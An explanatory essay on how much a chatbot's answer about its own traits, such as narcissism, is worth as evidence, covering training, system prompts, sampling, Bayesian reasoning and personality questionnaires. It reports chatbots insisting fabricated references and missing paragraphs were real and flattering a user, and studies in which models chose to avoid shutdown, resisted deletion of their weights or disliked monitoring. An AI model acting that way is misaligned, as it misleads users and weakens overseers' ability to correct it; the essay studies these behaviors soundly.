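# Asking a chatbot whether AI has a human trait: what the answer is worth and how to test instead

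## What happens when a chatbot is asked about AI and a human trait

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a written conversation. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, so people also ask them about AI itself, often whether it has human traits such as narcissism, bias or recklessness. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own traits, states or likely behavior, including its answers to a questionnaire.

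*Are Chatbots Too Certain and Too Nice?* (Beitman, 2025) describes several months of work with ChatGPT and DeepSeek that left Beitman, a physician, frustrated and then angry. The chatbot kept confirming references that did not exist or whose links led to a different article. It dropped paragraphs from a text and then insisted that they were there. Sometimes it admitted that a reference was false but added that the statement was true of the field in general. It also flattered him. Beitman thought this behavior resembled narcissism and said so to ChatGPT, which replied, "No. It is algorithmic overconfidence."

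He also asked both chatbots whether they had the traits on his list, and both agreed that they did. So ChatGPT answered both no and yes to roughly the same question. Beitman wondered whether the yes was only more agreeableness, then leaned toward thinking that the chatbots might be right about themselves. The essay doesn't include transcripts, model versions or the exact wording of his questions, so nobody can rerun the exchange. ChatGPT's no is also odd because it rejected the word but conceded that it was overconfident in its own errors, which is more or less what he had been complaining about.

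### How the answer comes about

Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text, with the single task of predicting what comes next in a document. To do this well on novels, speeches and forum threads, the network has to model the people in them, including their motives and tempers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the alignment blog of Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the trained network to an author who can write many characters.

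Some characters in the training text are machines. In one demonstration the essay describes, the experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal, so stories about AI are the more likely source. A chatbot's confession of narcissism could also come from its training text, and later models may well learn from essays like Beitman's.

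In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such text matters. They trained four versions of a fairly small model that differed only in their training text about AI. They cast each version as an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one acceptable and one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up only about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, but the rate did not rise on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents. Further training, the same for all versions, narrowed but did not close the gap between the ordinary version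 and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

For someone reading a chatbot's self-description this is awkward. A model may call AI narcissistic because it has read that AI is narcissistic, which is hearsay. Yet the same reading may also tilt what the model chooses when it plays an AI, and then the hearsay becomes partly true of it. (The choices in this experiment were themselves multiple-choice answers, so they show the tilt only on paper.)

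A network that has learned only to predict text can continue a dialogue, but it doesn't consistently speak as one character. Post-training, which comes after the model has learned from a large body of text, teaches it to answer as an assistant and how to speak of itself. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it to make the replies they prefer more likely. This produces the assistant character, the speaker with a name and a manner in whose voice the model answers. Developers can also aim for particular traits. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as building values and manner into the model itself, which has a more stable effect than giving it an instruction.

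The human writing a chatbot was trained on still shows in its answers. In a reply on why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. The claim about the blazer is clearly not self-knowledge, and a sentence such as "I tend to be overconfident" comes out of the same process, though it sounds more plausible. It is an open question how much of an assistant's behavior the character accounts for, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure.

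Another influence is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that a single line there can create or reverse something that looks like self-love. They gave models lists of good and bad words and had them attach one of two chatbot names to each word. In ChatGPT's public web app, the model GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini on 98% of items. Through the programming interface (API), which lacks the app's instructions, the figure fell to 53%, close to chance. It rose to 94% when the researchers added a line telling the model that it was ChatGPT, and dropped to 0.2% when the line said instead that it was Gemini.

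Users have little means of knowing what that hidden text contains, or even how long it is. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) estimated its length from the bill. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Either the developer or the intermediary service that carried Parikh's queries had added more than a thousand tokens before the question to Grok, and the surplus was the same on every message. The bill does not show what the added text contains, and it may not count all of it, since several OpenAI models gave the date without any charge for the text that would have supplied it.

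The chatbot's input also includes the conversation so far. By the time Beitman brought up narcissism, that may have included pages of complaint. One known influence on a chatbot's answers is sycophancy, telling users what they appear to want to hear. Fortune (2026) lists ChatGPT and DeepSeek among the chatbots that Stanford researchers examined in a study of it. Sycophancy is a fairly good explanation for the yes that Beitman received but a poor one for the no, because he had just suggested the opposite.

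The last ingredient is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If *c* stands for everything in the input (system prompt, conversation, question), the probability of a whole answer made of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i \mid c,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

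Each token depends on the ones already drawn. Suppose the first word is "No" six times in ten and "Yes" four times in ten. After "No", the model is likely to continue with something that fits that answer, such as a phrase like "algorithmic overconfidence". The explanation can therefore be a result of the verdict rather than the reason for it. When a model writes out some reasoning first, the random choice just happens earlier, because the reasoning is sampled too.

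A chatbot's answer to a single question can depend on both chance and wording, as Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) illustrate in *CAPTA*. They asked each model 20 times to pick one African animal from a list of six. Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice, while Gemini 3.7 Flash picked the zebra 17 times and the lion three times. When asked instead which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, both models picked the lion every time, as did the two other models in the comparison.

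### What the question is about

The question "Is AI narcissistic?" may be about AI systems in general, the particular model, the assistant character or the current conversation, and the model has different information to draw on for each.

For information on AI in general, a chatbot relies on its training text, which stops at some date before the model's release and so leaves out later systems. A chatbot that can search the web may find pages on those systems, but then it relays what other people wrote. Without such help, GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models lacked even the current date in Parikh's tests.

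Training text is an even worse source on the particular model being asked, because most writing about a model appears after its release. A model's name is the simplest thing to check. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. Of the 250 replies, 20 (8%) gave the exact model. More than half were true but incomplete, typically giving just the developer or the model family. Another 10.4% named a different model from the same company, and 25.2% named another company's model. All ten replies from DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the name gpt-4o-mini, and all ten from Claude Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5. Users of a chat app would probably see fewer such errors, because the operator normally puts the name in the system prompt and the model repeats it.

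Asking again does not expose an error like that. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) had already found this problem in models from 2023. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 slightly different ways. GPT-4 was right 54% of the time overall. When all 32 answers agreed, it was right 91% of the time, so consistent answers were more reliable but still wrong in about one case in ten.

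A model that gets its own name wrong could still describe its traits correctly. The company chooses the name, whereas a trait is a matter of how the model behaves, and a model could in principle have some access to its behavior without having access to its name. But the mistake is a reason not to assume that a model can correctly report facts about itself that any outsider can look up.

Post-training may have taught the model to recite a description of its assistant character, but its behavior may or may not match that description. Of the four subjects, the model is best placed to answer questions about the present conversation, as long as the text still fits into the input, because it can draw on the transcript much as it would on any other document. Even on this subject, Beitman's chatbot insisted that missing paragraphs were still there.

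Philosophers disagree about which of these things a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to one conversation's thread of memory, not the abstract model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a view on which the mind changes when the internal activity that goes with one persona gives way to that of another mid-conversation, so a single chat could involve more than one mind. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six framings of an AI self, ranging from the weights (the numbers learned in training) to the character and the whole system around it.

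Training can change what a chatbot's "I" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on plain statements identifying them as their weights, a running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The statements contained no wishes or value judgments. Versions trained on "I am my weights" rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and those trained on "I am this running process" rejected its termination 52 points more often. Mostly, they did not become more protective of anything else. Hao and Ho note that developers' published guidelines don't specify what "I" refers to. The "I" in a chatbot's "I am not narcissistic" therefore has no fixed meaning unless the question supplies one. For a test, the sensible choice is a named model with known settings.

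### Narcissism as something to observe

The predicate needs the same care as the subject. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions now hold. A glass on a shelf is fragile even when nothing is hitting it. A trait is a broad disposition that shows in many situations, such as agreeableness or narcissism. Psychologists make such broad words concrete with the act frequency approach, which Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) summarize as the idea that personality dispositions are anchored in everyday acts. *Narcissistic Acts in Everyday Life* (Buss and Chiodo, 1991) applied this idea to narcissism. Bragging is an obvious example of a narcissistic act. Calling a person narcissistic is then, at least in part, a claim about how often the person does certain things, which an observer can count.

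Beitman's complaints translate fairly easily:

| Beitman's heading | What he reported | What an observer could count |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Insisted that false references were accurate and missing paragraphs present | Errors that the chatbot repeats after a valid correction |
| Reality distortion | Recast a false reference as true of the field in general | Accounts of its earlier statements that the transcript contradicts |
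| Ingratiation | Lavish praise and thanks | Praise for weak work as warm as for strong work |
| Power seeking | Hints that it was an indispensable authority | Replies that steer the user away from other sources of help |

The third row fits poorly with the rest. Narcissism in the usual sense involves a belief in one's own superiority and a sense of entitlement, but in this row the chatbot praises the user. Beitman reads this as narcissistic charm, but "sycophancy" is a plainer name for it. Acts that go together in people do not necessarily go together in a language model, so a chatbot may do a great deal of what is in one row and very little of what is in the others. In that case, "narcissism" would be too broad a word for what it does.

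None of these counts requires deciding whether the system feels anything. Lehr and colleagues assume that language models lack sentience, and they still measured self-preference. Such a test can show that a system acts as a narcissist would under stated conditions, which is what matters to someone relying on its references. It can't provide a clinical diagnosis, because that also concerns a person's inner life.

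ChatGPT's alternative label can be examined in the same way. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study of how well chatbots judge their own performance, in which one played Pictionary badly and did not recognize it. Simple overconfidence of this kind should appear on any subject, so the chatbot should be as stubborn about a stranger's birth date as about its own merits. A narcissistic chatbot should also favor itself. The word-association experiments did find such a bias in GPT-4o, which makes the flat "No" hard to accept. But a preference among brand names is only a small part of narcissism, and GPT-4o favored whichever name the system prompt had assigned it.

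## How much a yes or a no should change one's mind

Suppose that someone asks a named model, with known settings, whether it is narcissistic, and the model answers no. A fairly simple argument says that this should hardly change anyone's mind:

1. An answer is evidence about a trait only if it would probably have been different had the trait been different.
2. Post-training, the text that the model learned from and the wording of the question shape the answer whatever the trait.
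3. So the answer is weak evidence about the trait.

The conclusion is mostly right, but the argument for it is incomplete. People also learn from others how to talk about themselves, and their answers are sometimes good evidence.

### What makes an answer evidence

When a friend on the phone says that it is raining, the listener learns something about the weather, because the rain is part of why the friend said so. A recording of the same sentence, played a year later, carries no information about today's weather. Šekrst (2026) uses a similar comparison in *Who Put the I in AI?* to argue that a model's report is testimony about a state only if the state helped produce the report. To check this, one can keep the question the same, change the state and see whether the report changes too.

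A chatbot's answer can be evidence of a trait even if the trait didn't cause the answer. If a developer trains a model not to flatter users and also trains it to say that it doesn't, the behavior and the description have a common cause, so the description is some evidence of the behavior. If another developer trains only the description, that connection doesn't exist. Users usually can't tell which kind of training a model had.

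The likelihood ratio covers both kinds of link. It is how probable an answer is if the trait is present, divided by how probable it is if the trait is absent. With *T* for the trait and *a* for the answer, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(T\mid a)}{P(\text{not }T\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid T)}{P(a\mid \text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}$$

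The fraction on the far right is the odds before the answer, the fraction on the left is the odds after it, and the one in between is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. The percentages in the following example are fictitious, and it starts from even odds, a probability of 50% that the model has the trait:

| Observation | Probability with the trait | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the trait afterwards |
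|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says "no" | 95% | 97% | 0.98 | 49.5% |
| The model says "yes" | 5% | 3% | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| A behavioral test is positive | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| A behavioral test is negative | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

The "no" is nearly worthless as evidence because the model would almost certainly have said it with or without the trait. The "yes" changes the probability much more, but in this example it occurs only about 4% of the time. Its effect also depends on the exact rates. If the two small percentages were swapped, so that models without the trait said "yes" slightly more often, the same "yes" would lower the probability to 37.5%. If a leading question raised the rates of "yes" to 60% with the trait and 58% without it, a "yes" would move the probability only to 50.8%. Beitman's chatbots said "yes" to a frustrated man with a list of their faults, so his case may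 be closer to the leading-question example.

Nobody who asks a chatbot the question knows the real percentages. To estimate them, a researcher would need some models with the trait and some without, and would have to tell them apart without relying on their answers.

### How far training fixes the answer

Šekrst was able to trace the denial of consciousness to its origin in OLMo 2, an open model, because its developers have released its intermediate versions and much of its training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for the general text used first in training, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues for the first stage of post-training. During a later stage, which made preferred replies more likely, the share of replies claiming consciousness fell from 25.2% to 12.4% when the question had no special framing.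 The people or programs that pick the preferred replies see only text, so this procedure would not reveal a false denial.

The wording of the request also affected the answers. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When Šekrst asked for one word and no hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious nine times. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed consciousness 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with details such as river walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25 entries. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak raised the share of replies claiming consciousness from 8.0% to 32.4% on directly worded questions.

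This version of OLMo 2 has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots. But larger models also claim human experiences, as the Claude model with the navy blue blazer did. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times.

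Consciousness is also a special case, because developers have obvious reasons to care what their chatbots say about it. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) studied other traits in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They gave a questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. One scale measured how much a model described itself as warm and contented, with items such as "even little things can make me happy". The score rose after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs, on average by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

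Training on one subject can also change what a model says on another. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The trained models also expressed sadness about shutdown and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, though neither was in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. Such a model's answer to a question about monitoring would come from training on a different topic, and would be a poor guide to how the model worked.

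All this shows that training and wording strongly influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the trait has no influence, as "whatever the trait" implies. Šekrst recognizes this gap, noting that human talk about feelings is learned too, but is useful because separate evidence shows that it varies with the feelings. She therefore concludes that nobody has shown this dependence in the models, which is a weaker claim than saying it is absent.

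A model's answers about itself can depend to some extent on its internal states. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They built probes, which are measures calculated from a model's internal activity, for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, then asked the models to rate the same four states from 0 to 9. When they shifted the internal activity along the direction that a probe measures, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state.

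However, the ratings had little to do with the model's state before the question. Where ratings and probe readings were correlated at all, the probe explained about 2% of the variation in ratings when Martorell and Bianchi read it before the question, and 13.6% when they read it afterwards. Asking the question changed the model's internal activity a lot, but a question about the length of the previous reply changed it just as much. A rating may therefore partly reflect a state that the question caused. These were passing states within a conversation, and a trait such as narcissism should be steadier, but that doesn't make the answer more reliable if the model does not draw on the trait when it answers.

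Given what is now known, a chatbot's yes or no is weak evidence about whether an AI has a human trait. Training strongly influences the answer in ways unrelated to the trait, and a link between the answer and the trait has yet to be shown. Nobody therefore has good grounds for putting the answer's likelihood ratio far from 1, which would mean that an AI with the trait is much more or less likely to give that answer than one without it. Studies that compare what models say with what they do often find gaps, which also suggests that the answer is weak evidence.

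### Asking again, and asking other models

Collecting many weak answers makes up for their weakness only to the extent that each one is separate evidence. In the fictitious example, a single "yes" has a ratio of 1.67. If ten of them counted as separate evidence, the ratios would multiply to about 165, and the probability would rise from 50% to 99.4%.

Asking one model the same question in ten fresh conversations gives a better estimate of how often it says yes, because only the random sampling differs each time. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model without the trait would say yes just as often. Asking ten times within one conversation is worse, because each new answer also depends on the earlier ones.

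When the correct answers are known, researchers can check how well agreement between answers predicts correctness. Jacomy and Borra found it a fairly good sign for birth dates. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested harder, graduate-level questions with four options each, using 50 answers per question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. Agreement and correctness were positively but weakly linked in all of Ding's comparisons, and the link was weakest where the model was most consistent.

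Having the model check its own work also adds little, because the check comes from the same network as the answer. Ding tested two kinds of self-check with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 of the hard questions. One had the model state its confidence as a number, and the other used the probability it assigned to its answer being true. Their correlations with correctness were 0.21 and 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and with so few questions either could be due to chance. A chatbot that "double-checks" whether it is narcissistic has even less to check, because there is no calculation to redo.

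Answers from different companies' models are more independent than repeated answers from one model, but less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of such questions. More accurate models also had more errors in common. Ding found a similar overlap between GPT and Claude models in an exploratory check, though only for the smaller ones.

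Companies train on much the same web text and want roughly the same sort of assistant, so we should expect their models to describe themselves in similar ways. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models described themselves more warmly after post-training at all 11 organizations in their sample. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, attributes denials of consciousness more to training reward than to any underlying functional state. If that is right, a unanimous no from 115 models would mostly reflect how the industry trains them and should not be counted as 115 independent pieces of evidence.

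### Why people's answers are worth more

Psychologists sometimes measure narcissism with a single question. Konrath, Meier and Bushman (2014), in *Development and Validation of the Single Item Narcissism Scale (SINS)*, tested such a question in 11 studies with 2,250 participants. The answers correlated with longer narcissism scales but not with self-esteem, so the question apparently did not just pick out people who think well of themselves. Konrath and colleagues still recommend the longer scales when there is time.

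Questionnaires may agree because they share the same fault, so psychologists also compare them with other sources, such as the judgment of people who know the respondent, later behavior or, as in *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview*, a clinical interview. Psychologists came to rely on human self-reports through checks like these, and stopped relying on them where they failed the checks. A chatbot may give the same answer word for word, but the checks were done on people. According to Plisiecki and colleagues, nobody had shown that the human questionnaires researchers usually give to models measure anything in models.

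People make things up about themselves too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), whom Šekrst cites, found that people confidently explain their own behavior in situations where their explanations can't reflect the real cause. That is a reason to doubt those explanations, but it doesn't make a chatbot's more credible. The finding also concerns the causes of behavior, so it doesn't discredit every kind of self-report. A person can be wrong about why she interrupted a colleague and still be a decent source on whether her tooth hurts, because reports of pain vary with the injury in ways that others can observe. A chatbot's statements about its personality have hardly any record so far.

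### Weak evidence and confessions

Weak evidence is useful only if we know which way it points. By the arithmetic above, a ratio of 0.98 lowers the probability a little. But a boastful system might deny being narcissistic more often than a modest one would, or less often. If we can't tell which, the sensible ratio to use is 1, which leaves the probability unchanged.

Šekrst would go further and exclude trained denials altogether, as a court excludes evidence that would mislead a jury. She worries that readers give a sentence beginning with "I" too much weight because it looks like a first-person report. Someone who works with likelihood ratios doesn't need this rule, because a ratio of 1 leaves their estimate unchanged. But most readers of a company's safety report or a news story don't work with likelihood ratios, so the stricter rule has some merit there. Šekrst also applies it to trained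 claims of consciousness, so it doesn't favor either side.

Confessions seem to deserve more weight than denials. Courts give some credit to a statement that damages the person who makes it, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they are true. By this reasoning, false confessions are rare, so the ratio for a confession is high, and the yes that Beitman got should outweigh ChatGPT's no.

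The reasoning depends on a confession having a downside for whoever makes it, and for a chatbot it may have none. The yes that Beitman got may have been sycophancy. Training can also make a model more or less likely to confess. The second scale that Plisiecki and colleagues used measures how readily a model ascribes distress, flaws and dubious ambitions to itself, and one of the statements behind it is "gaining power is one of my ambitions". Post-training hardly changed the average score on this scale, but it moved individual models' scores by as much as 0.41 up and 0.39 down. One model's score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after a single round. A model whose developer rewards humility will confess to much more than one whose developer discourages such talk, even if the two treat users the same way.

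A low score also didn't mean that the model was unable to use the language of distress. Among 41 models in an earlier round, the quarter with the lowest scores agreed with statements of distress at a level of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when playing a typical person.

A chatbot's admission that it has a human trait is stronger evidence if the question was neutral and the developer is known to have trained against such admissions. It is strongest when it is specific. If the chatbot says, "I sometimes insist on a citation after you have shown me that it is false," the user can check the transcript for this behavior and rely on what it shows instead of on the admission.

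### The proposal to train better reports

If self-reports are unreliable because nobody trains models to make them accurate, developers could try training them to. Perez and Long (2023) proposed this in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They wanted to find out whether AI systems might have states that matter morally, such as pain, desires or conscious experience, which is a harder problem than testing for narcissism. They regarded the self-reports of existing models as spurious, for much the same reasons as above, but thought that this could change.

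Perez and Long's plan starts with questions about the model that have known answers, such as whether it can access the internet, how accurate it is on a given topic, whether it wrote a particular passage, and how it would reply to a certain question. Trainers reward correct answers and keep whole categories of questions back for a later test. Good results on those categories would suggest that the model had learned something general about reporting on itself. Perez and Long hope this skill would carry over to questions whose answers no outsider can check, such as whether the model has desires.

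A model could also do well because it has read about similar models, or because it produces many answers and draws conclusions from them as an outsider would. Perez and Long therefore suggest removing relevant passages from the training text and limiting how much the model can reason before it answers. They also suggest training a control model in as similar a way as possible, but without questions about itself, so that "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" becomes "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The experimenters then divide the probability that the specially trained model claims a desire by the probability that the control does. If these were 30% and 10%, the ratio would be 3.

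Perez and Long read a ratio above 1 as a sign that evidence from inside the model favors the claim. Their ratio compares two ways of training a model, whereas the likelihood ratio defined earlier compares models with and without the state. A result of 3 would show that training the model on questions about itself made it more likely to claim desires. Inferring actual desires from that result assumes the training taught what it was supposed to teach.

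Perez and Long also propose testing whether a model's answers stay the same when the question is trivially reworded, when it is leading in either direction ("You're conscious, right?" or "You're not conscious, right?"), and when training changes in ways that ought not to matter, such as the order of the examples. Inconsistent answers would discredit the model's reports, but they would not show that the state is absent. In Perez and Long's example, a parrot that says both that it can feel pain and that it cannot may well feel pain anyway.

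The training might create the state it is meant to detect, and this problem has no easy fix. If a developer rewards a model both for saying that it has a certain preference and for telling the truth, the model can most reliably earn both rewards by having the preference. Perez and Long acknowledged that all of this was tentative, and three years later *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as far from having models that introspect accurately.

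The plan looks easier to carry out for narcissism in the behavioral sense, because observers can count how often a model repeats an error after a valid correction and compare the count with the model's own prediction. They don't have to go from questions with an answer key to questions without one, which is the step that worries critics most. With enough models and predictions, they could even estimate the likelihood ratio of a yes or a no, which anyone who asks the question now has to guess.

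## Personality questionnaires given to models

One way to get more than an uninformative yes or no is to give the model a personality inventory, a standard questionnaire that breaks a trait such as agreeableness into many small statements about everyday habits and feelings. Psychologists have spent decades checking these inventories on people, and researchers have been giving them to language models since at least GPT-3. Anyone can compare a model's score with the scores of other models or of people. But each answer is still a self-report, so the score is only useful to the extent that the model's answers match its behavior.

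### How a model takes the test

Most of these studies measure the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and distress). The questionnaire, or inventory, is a list of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party", each rated on a scale, often from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate". The researcher puts the instructions, the items and the scale into the prompt and tells the model to reply with numbers only.

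"I am the life of the party" counts toward extraversion, so a model that answers 4 gets four points. A statement such as "I don't talk a lot" counts against it. There the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, and an answer of 2 also becomes four points. The trait score is the average over all the items for that trait. With ten items, answers *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ and points *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, this is

$$S=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i,\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}x_i & \text{if agreeing indicates the trait}\\ 6-x_i & \text{if agreeing indicates its opposite}\end{cases}$$

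Because a model's answers are partly random, researchers usually repeat the whole test in fresh conversations and report the average and the spread. Some instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers.

Narcissism questionnaires work the same way. *AI Psychometrics* describes giving models the Short Dark Tetrad, which has seven items each for narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy and sadism.

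### The scores so far

In *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT*, Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT several personality tests ten times each. They concluded that it perceived itself as highly open and agreeable. It scored 82.6% for agreeableness, against a human average of 75.4%, but its openness score was only about three points above the human average. On a 70-item test of dark traits, it averaged 2.03 out of 5 for narcissism, lower than about 85% of the people who had taken the test. A single run could be misleading, since ChatGPT's egoism score was among the lowest 10% in one run and higher than most people's in two others. Rutinowski and colleagues added that their results assume the tests are valid measures, which they thought open to challenge.

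A year later, Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly (2024), in *Behind the Screen*, ran the dark-trait test 100 times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overall scores were again low, at 1.62 and 1.87 out of 5. When they assigned the models an antagonistic personality before the test, GPT-3.5's score rose to 2.82 and GPT-4's to 4.38. The low scores therefore describe the default assistant character, which an operator can replace with a line of text.

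*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that early models such as GPT-3 often had elevated dark traits, whereas modern ones consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average agreeableness scores of 4.24 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 4.27 for GPT-4o and 4.27 for GPT-5, compared with an average of 3.66 for people. These models come from very different stages of development, so a test that gives them nearly the same score can't be measuring much of how they differ.

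The profile depends on whom the model is describing. *Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (2025) gave a 50-item inventory to two versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini, in English and Polish. The researchers asked the chatbots to answer "according to who or what you are" and then checked with the question "Do these answers characterize you?" Often the chatbot said no and explained that it had answered as a typical human might. The researchers then kept asking until it confirmed that it was answering as a chatbot. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced scored higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability in their last set of answers than in their first, and lower on extraversion and agreeableness.

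The chatbots' final answers put them below the human norm for agreeableness, while most other studies put models above it. These results don't show which answers are more accurate. The procedure also favored answers given as an AI, because the follow-up questions stopped only when the chatbot agreed that it was speaking as one. Some scores were also unstable. For Gemini Advanced in Polish, the typical deviation between runs was almost one point on the five-point scale.

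### Consistent scores and valid scores

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability, meaning how consistent its scores are, and its validity, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

A common index of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the items for one trait rise and fall together. For *k* items,

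$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where σᵢ² is the variance of item *i* across respondents and the bottom of the fraction is the variance of their total scores. If the items move together perfectly and vary equally, alpha is 1. If they are unrelated, it is 0. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

Cronbach's alpha can't show why answers to different items are correlated. If some respondents always choose the flattering answer and others never do, alpha will be high, but the score will measure how readily they flatter themselves. Alpha also requires differences between respondents, so it can't be calculated for a model that gives identical answers in every run. Researchers therefore have to create variation, and the meaning of their result depends on what they vary.

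Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to validate such a test for models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The team tested 18 models with a 300-item Big Five inventory, a 44-item one and 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression and creativity. To create variation, they combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite holiday is Halloween") with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented each item separately, so no answer could influence the next.

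The models that had only learned to predict text gave unreliable answers. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, for example, had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. The version of the same size that Google trained further to follow instructions averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among models with this further training, larger ones generally gave more reliable answers.

To test validity, the team checked whether a model's scores for the same trait matched on the long and short inventories. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest PaLM model, but close to zero for the Llama 2 models without further training. A trait's two scores also had to agree with each other much more than with scores for other traits. Five of the 18 models reached the team's threshold, an average gap of at least 0.40 between these correlations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was 0.28. The scores also had to relate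 to scores on the other questionnaires as they do in people, where, for example, more agreeable people tend to be less aggressive. The larger models with further training mostly passed.

These checks all compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the models write social media posts and used separate software to rate the personality the posts expressed. The questionnaire scores and the software's ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

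That result is strong, but it applies only to models that were assigned a personality. Each post came from a prompt that described the model as, for example, "extremely" talkative or "a bit" lazy, and the questionnaire scores came from the same prompts. The correlation shows that a model told to play an extravert does so both on a questionnaire and in a post. It doesn't show that the ordinary assistant's score, with no assigned personality, predicts its behavior. The reliability figures have a similar limit because they come from 1,250 characters with biographies.

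Serapio-García warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can score as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks. His published paper claims validity only for some models under specific prompts. Testing whether the default scores predict behavior requires studies that measure the behavior separately.

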